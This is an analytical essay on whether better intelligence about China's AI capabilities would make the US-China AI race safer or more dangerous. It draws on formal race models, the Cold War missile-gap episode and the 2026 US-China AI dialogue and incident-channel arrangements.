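American officials can't rule out that a Chinese laboratory has a strong model it hasn't released. Better intelligence could make the race more dangerous, because in the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, teams that know more about each other can end up taking bigger risks. It could also make both countries safer, if doubt speeds up the race by leading each government to prepare for the worst its rival might be doing.

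### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

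A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only with a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking therefore earns the laggard at most s − Δ, while letting the leader win earns it (1 − e) × s. The laggard stays behind if:

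(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ

This simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses exactly Δ ÷ e, or complete safety if its lead is at least e. For smaller leads:

risk of disaster = 1 − Δ ÷ e

At maximum enmity, the risk is 20 percent with a lead of 0.8 and 90 percent with a lead of 0.1. If enmity falls to 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough to eliminate the risk.

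Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two other cases. In one, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. Weak teams then gamble and strong ones are careful. In the other, teams don't even know their own capability. Their formulas give these average risks for two teams:

| µ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows only itself | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
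| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, knowing the rival's strength raises the risk of disaster from 33 to 42 percent. When teams know only their own strength, the winner takes a big risk only if it is weak, and because the stronger team wins, this happens only when both teams are weak. When they also know each other's strength, the winner takes a big risk whenever the two are close. At these settings, the winner has at least a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster in 25 percent of races when teams know only their own strength, and in 44 percent when they also know their rival's.

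In the last row, by contrast, where there is less enmity and corner-cutting matters more relative to skill, learning about the rival makes the race safer. So the paper's claim that information raises the danger always holds when teams start out knowing nothing, but only sometimes when a team that already knows its own skill learns about its rival, which is mostly the situation governments are in.

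Even where ignorance is safer, a government has a selfish reason to want to know how far ahead it is. Suppose enmity is 1 and the true lead is 0.3, but the leader thinks its lead is 0.8 and sets its safety level at 0.8. A laggard that knows the truth can win with a safety level just under 0.5. The leader then loses the race, although the risk of disaster is about 50 percent instead of the 70 percent it would have been if the leader had known its true lead.

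### Adding luck

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win by luck. If k is a country's capability minus its safety, then:

probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × (kA − kB)))

The parameter m measures the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably the country that is ahead wins. A country ahead by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6, and almost always when m is 30. When m is infinite, the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

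Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety raises the chance of winning more. Decisiveness also determines whether knowing about a rival helps. Countries compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut corners if they discover they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races. If luck matters a lot, two close rivals can see that taking fewer precautions would gain them little, so they are more careful.

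In the plotted example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information becomes the riskier case when decisiveness (m) rises above 6. The added risk may be small, since at infinite decisiveness the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 percent at these settings whether or not the teams know about each other. Nobody can measure m for AI, so the threshold of 6 can't be applied directly to policy.

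Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which both countries run dangerous tests before either wins. The tests make both less careful, because a country's precautions can't protect it from its rival's accidents. This version fits AI better than a race with a single launch, since developers in both countries already run agents that can cause damage.

### How well the models fit the United States and China

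The trade-off between speed and safety is realistic; Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training is an example. The assumption that a disaster hurts everyone equally is more realistic for an AI that escapes control than for one that shuts down a single country's hospitals.

Other assumptions in Armstrong and colleagues' model fit the United States and China badly. Companies choose most of the precautions, and Anthropic's closest rivals are American, so an American laboratory might cut its testing even if China had no AI industry. In the model, adding teams raises the risk whenever capabilities are public. The two countries also have unequal information about each other's AI, since Chinese developers publish the weights of more of their strong models than American developers do.

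The models also leave out export controls. In them, a country that learns its rival is close can only change its precautions, but the US government can also restrict chips to try to widen the gap. News that China is close in AI could therefore lead to tighter controls without making any American laboratory less careful.

Whether a wider gap makes a race safer may depend on how hostile the rivals are. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. Anyone who, like Amodei, wants a longer American lead so that both sides can slow down has to assume that Beijing isn't highly hostile.

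Finally, both models assume that countries understand the odds even when they don't know their rival's capability. They leave out the possibility that a government is confident in a wrong estimate, as happened in the best-known case of uncertainty in the Cold War.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958, a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 of these missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. The Air Force privately expected hundreds as early as 1959, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

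These were estimates of what Soviet factories could build, not counts of missiles in place. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union without finding a large missile force, and President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed. But he wouldn't reveal the flights to support his view, and John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 election.

Better evidence came in August 1960, when a Corona satellite returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. In September 1961, after further missions, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The Soviet Union actually had four missiles, while the United States had about 40.

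By then the United States had acted on the larger estimates. In late 1957 it offered medium-range missiles to its NATO allies, and it later stationed some in Britain, Italy and Turkey. In March 1961, Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and faster production of Minuteman missiles, although his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters the month before that he saw no gap. The American force kept growing after the September estimate, and Emery-Xu and colleagues put it at more than 1,000 by 1965. Satellite evidence settled the argument about Soviet missiles too late to stop the American expansion, which already had budgets and supporters.

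In October 1961, the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, made the correct information public, announcing in a speech that the United States was far ahead. Some historians think this exposure of Soviet weakness was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year.

Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile gap as a race made dangerous by private information. Their description fits only loosely, since building more missiles isn't the same as cutting safety, and the American mistake was about Soviet strength. They contrast the missile gap with the race to launch a satellite, in which the Soviet lead was public and small, and the United States followed within four months. The atomic bomb is closer to the AI case. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

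The comparison between missiles and AI works best for chips because chips, like missiles, are made in factories, and analysts have to estimate how many a rival can make. Those estimates can be too high or too low. American officials overestimated Soviet missile production, but Kessler's 2025 forecast of Huawei's chip output was far too low.

The comparison fails for the models themselves, because even a perfect satellite wouldn't end the argument about Chinese AI the way Corona ended the one about missiles. Missiles need launch sites, and two analysts looking at the same photograph will usually agree on how many launchers it shows. Tests of an AI model leave much more room for disagreement about how far behind it is. The Soviet Union also couldn't turn four missiles into 500 overnight, but a developer can copy a finished model onto every machine it has.

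### China in American decisions

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to monitor China, urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. This was the first recommendation in its annual report. Critics, including the journalist Garrison Lovely, objected that the report contained little evidence that Beijing was itself racing to AGI. The closest program since then is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI for scientific research, not to reach AGI.

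The commission could make its proposal without knowing the size of the gap, because a possible Chinese programme was reason enough, as a possible German bomb had been for the scientists of the original Manhattan Project. But an American programme on that scale would itself give Beijing good evidence that a race had begun.

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States have also cited competition with China. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws, including Senator Ted Cruz, warned that differing state rules would slow American companies in that competition. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, citing the race with foreign adversaries.

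Both sides of the debate over releasing model weights have cited China. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's open-weight Llama models, which supported the case for keeping American weights secret. Within days, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and argued that open American models would help the United States stay ahead. That argument gained support after DeepSeek's success. The White House's 2025 AI plan encourages open-weight models, partly so that American ones become the standard abroad.

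None of these arguments depends much on how far ahead the United States is. In September 2026, for example, two weeks after Amodei asked American developers to slow down, Trump said that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the American lead was at least a year and possibly a year and a half, and that some people thought it was two.

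Trump's estimate of a one-year lead is much longer than Bessent's of three to six months or CAISI's of six to eight. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows it is well ahead can afford to be careful. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead would allow a year's slowdown. Trump instead treated the lead as something to protect by continuing as before. If a president reasons this way, evidence of a large lead won't slow the race, and evidence of a small one probably won't either.

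### The dialogue with China

Trump's government has nevertheless begun talking to China about AI. During his state visit in May 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, and Beijing later confirmed the agreement (South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026)). Biden administration officials had already met Chinese counterparts in Geneva to talk about AI two years earlier.

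Xi visited Washington in late September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a separate channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. Trump told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up," and ruled out sharing the technology.

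Bessent described the plans in more detail on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. Under the plans, either country could also alert the other directly to a serious incident. He said one purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

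The public still doesn't know what counts as serious. A week later, two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public also hadn't been told who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into websites or other systems in either country. Chan expects it to cover accidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, or it would have nothing to pass on.

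Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of 2026. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told leaders at the wider summit that day that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

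According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at the meeting that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved in the decision (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This extends Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would check compliance. They would have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a person must do to count as involved.

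The second addition is Trump's promise, made back in Washington on 20 November, that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had been adamant that regulation would help China lead. The promise came amid growing technology outages in the United States, after which Trump replaced the White House cyber director. There is no sign that a new estimate of Chinese AI changed his mind, and the outages seem a likelier reason.

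So far, the two governments have publicly agreed to share their views on AI's risks and benefits and to warn each other about serious incidents. They also expect to exchange testing methods. Neither has promised to tell the other how capable its unreleased models are, how many chips it has or what its largest data centres are doing. The dialogue might prevent a crisis after an accident, but it won't do much to show how far apart the two countries are in AI capability.

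The incident channel could reveal a little about capabilities anyway. If Beijing warned Washington that a laboratory's unreleased model had broken into an American network, it would also disclose that the model existed and what it could do. A government that wanted to hide a strong model would have a reason to stay silent after an accident. Triolo makes the related point that the channel's durability depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

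Talks also don't stop either government from misreading the other's precautions. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced the remote-access rule, which American officials see as closing a loophole. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and one Chinese expert in the Global Times article called such measures a new source of friction. Bessent said the military agreement would not affect the competition over AI.

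### When better intelligence would calm policy

Better intelligence is most likely to reduce the pressure to race when officials have been overestimating China and can publish what they find. Evidence about chips and large data centres has the best chance of meeting both conditions. Congress would have less reason to fund a crash programme if it learned that Chinese developers had closer to 2 million H100-equivalents than 5 million, or that a thorough search had ruled out a large secret data centre. But officials would have to reveal enough evidence to be believed, and Eisenhower was unwilling to do that with intelligence on Soviet weapons.

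The surprises of recent years, such as Huawei's phone and DeepSeek's R1, have mostly shown China to be more capable than US officials expected. Better intelligence would have alarmed officials earlier, but it might also have made these advances less of a shock. With a few months' warning, a government can work out a response rather than rush into whatever proposal is available, as it may if it first learns of an advance from the stock market's reaction.

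How much a small gap alarms officials depends on how much advantage they think a small lead gives. Suppose they learned that a Chinese laboratory had an unreleased model as good as the best American one. Officials who expect AI to automate AI research soon would have a strong reason to cut testing short, while those who care more about wide use of AI would have much less reason to hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that governments tend to see a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress. If so, intelligence reports about a close rival will become more alarming as AI development speeds up.

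Intelligence that reassures Washington of a long lead may frighten Beijing if it becomes public, as Gilpatric's speech may have frightened Moscow. *The IAEA Solution* examines a possible remedy, a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is of intermediate size. Both governments would need a fairly good shared estimate of the gap to know whether it was in that range, and the leader would have to be willing to share something, which Trump has so far refused to do.
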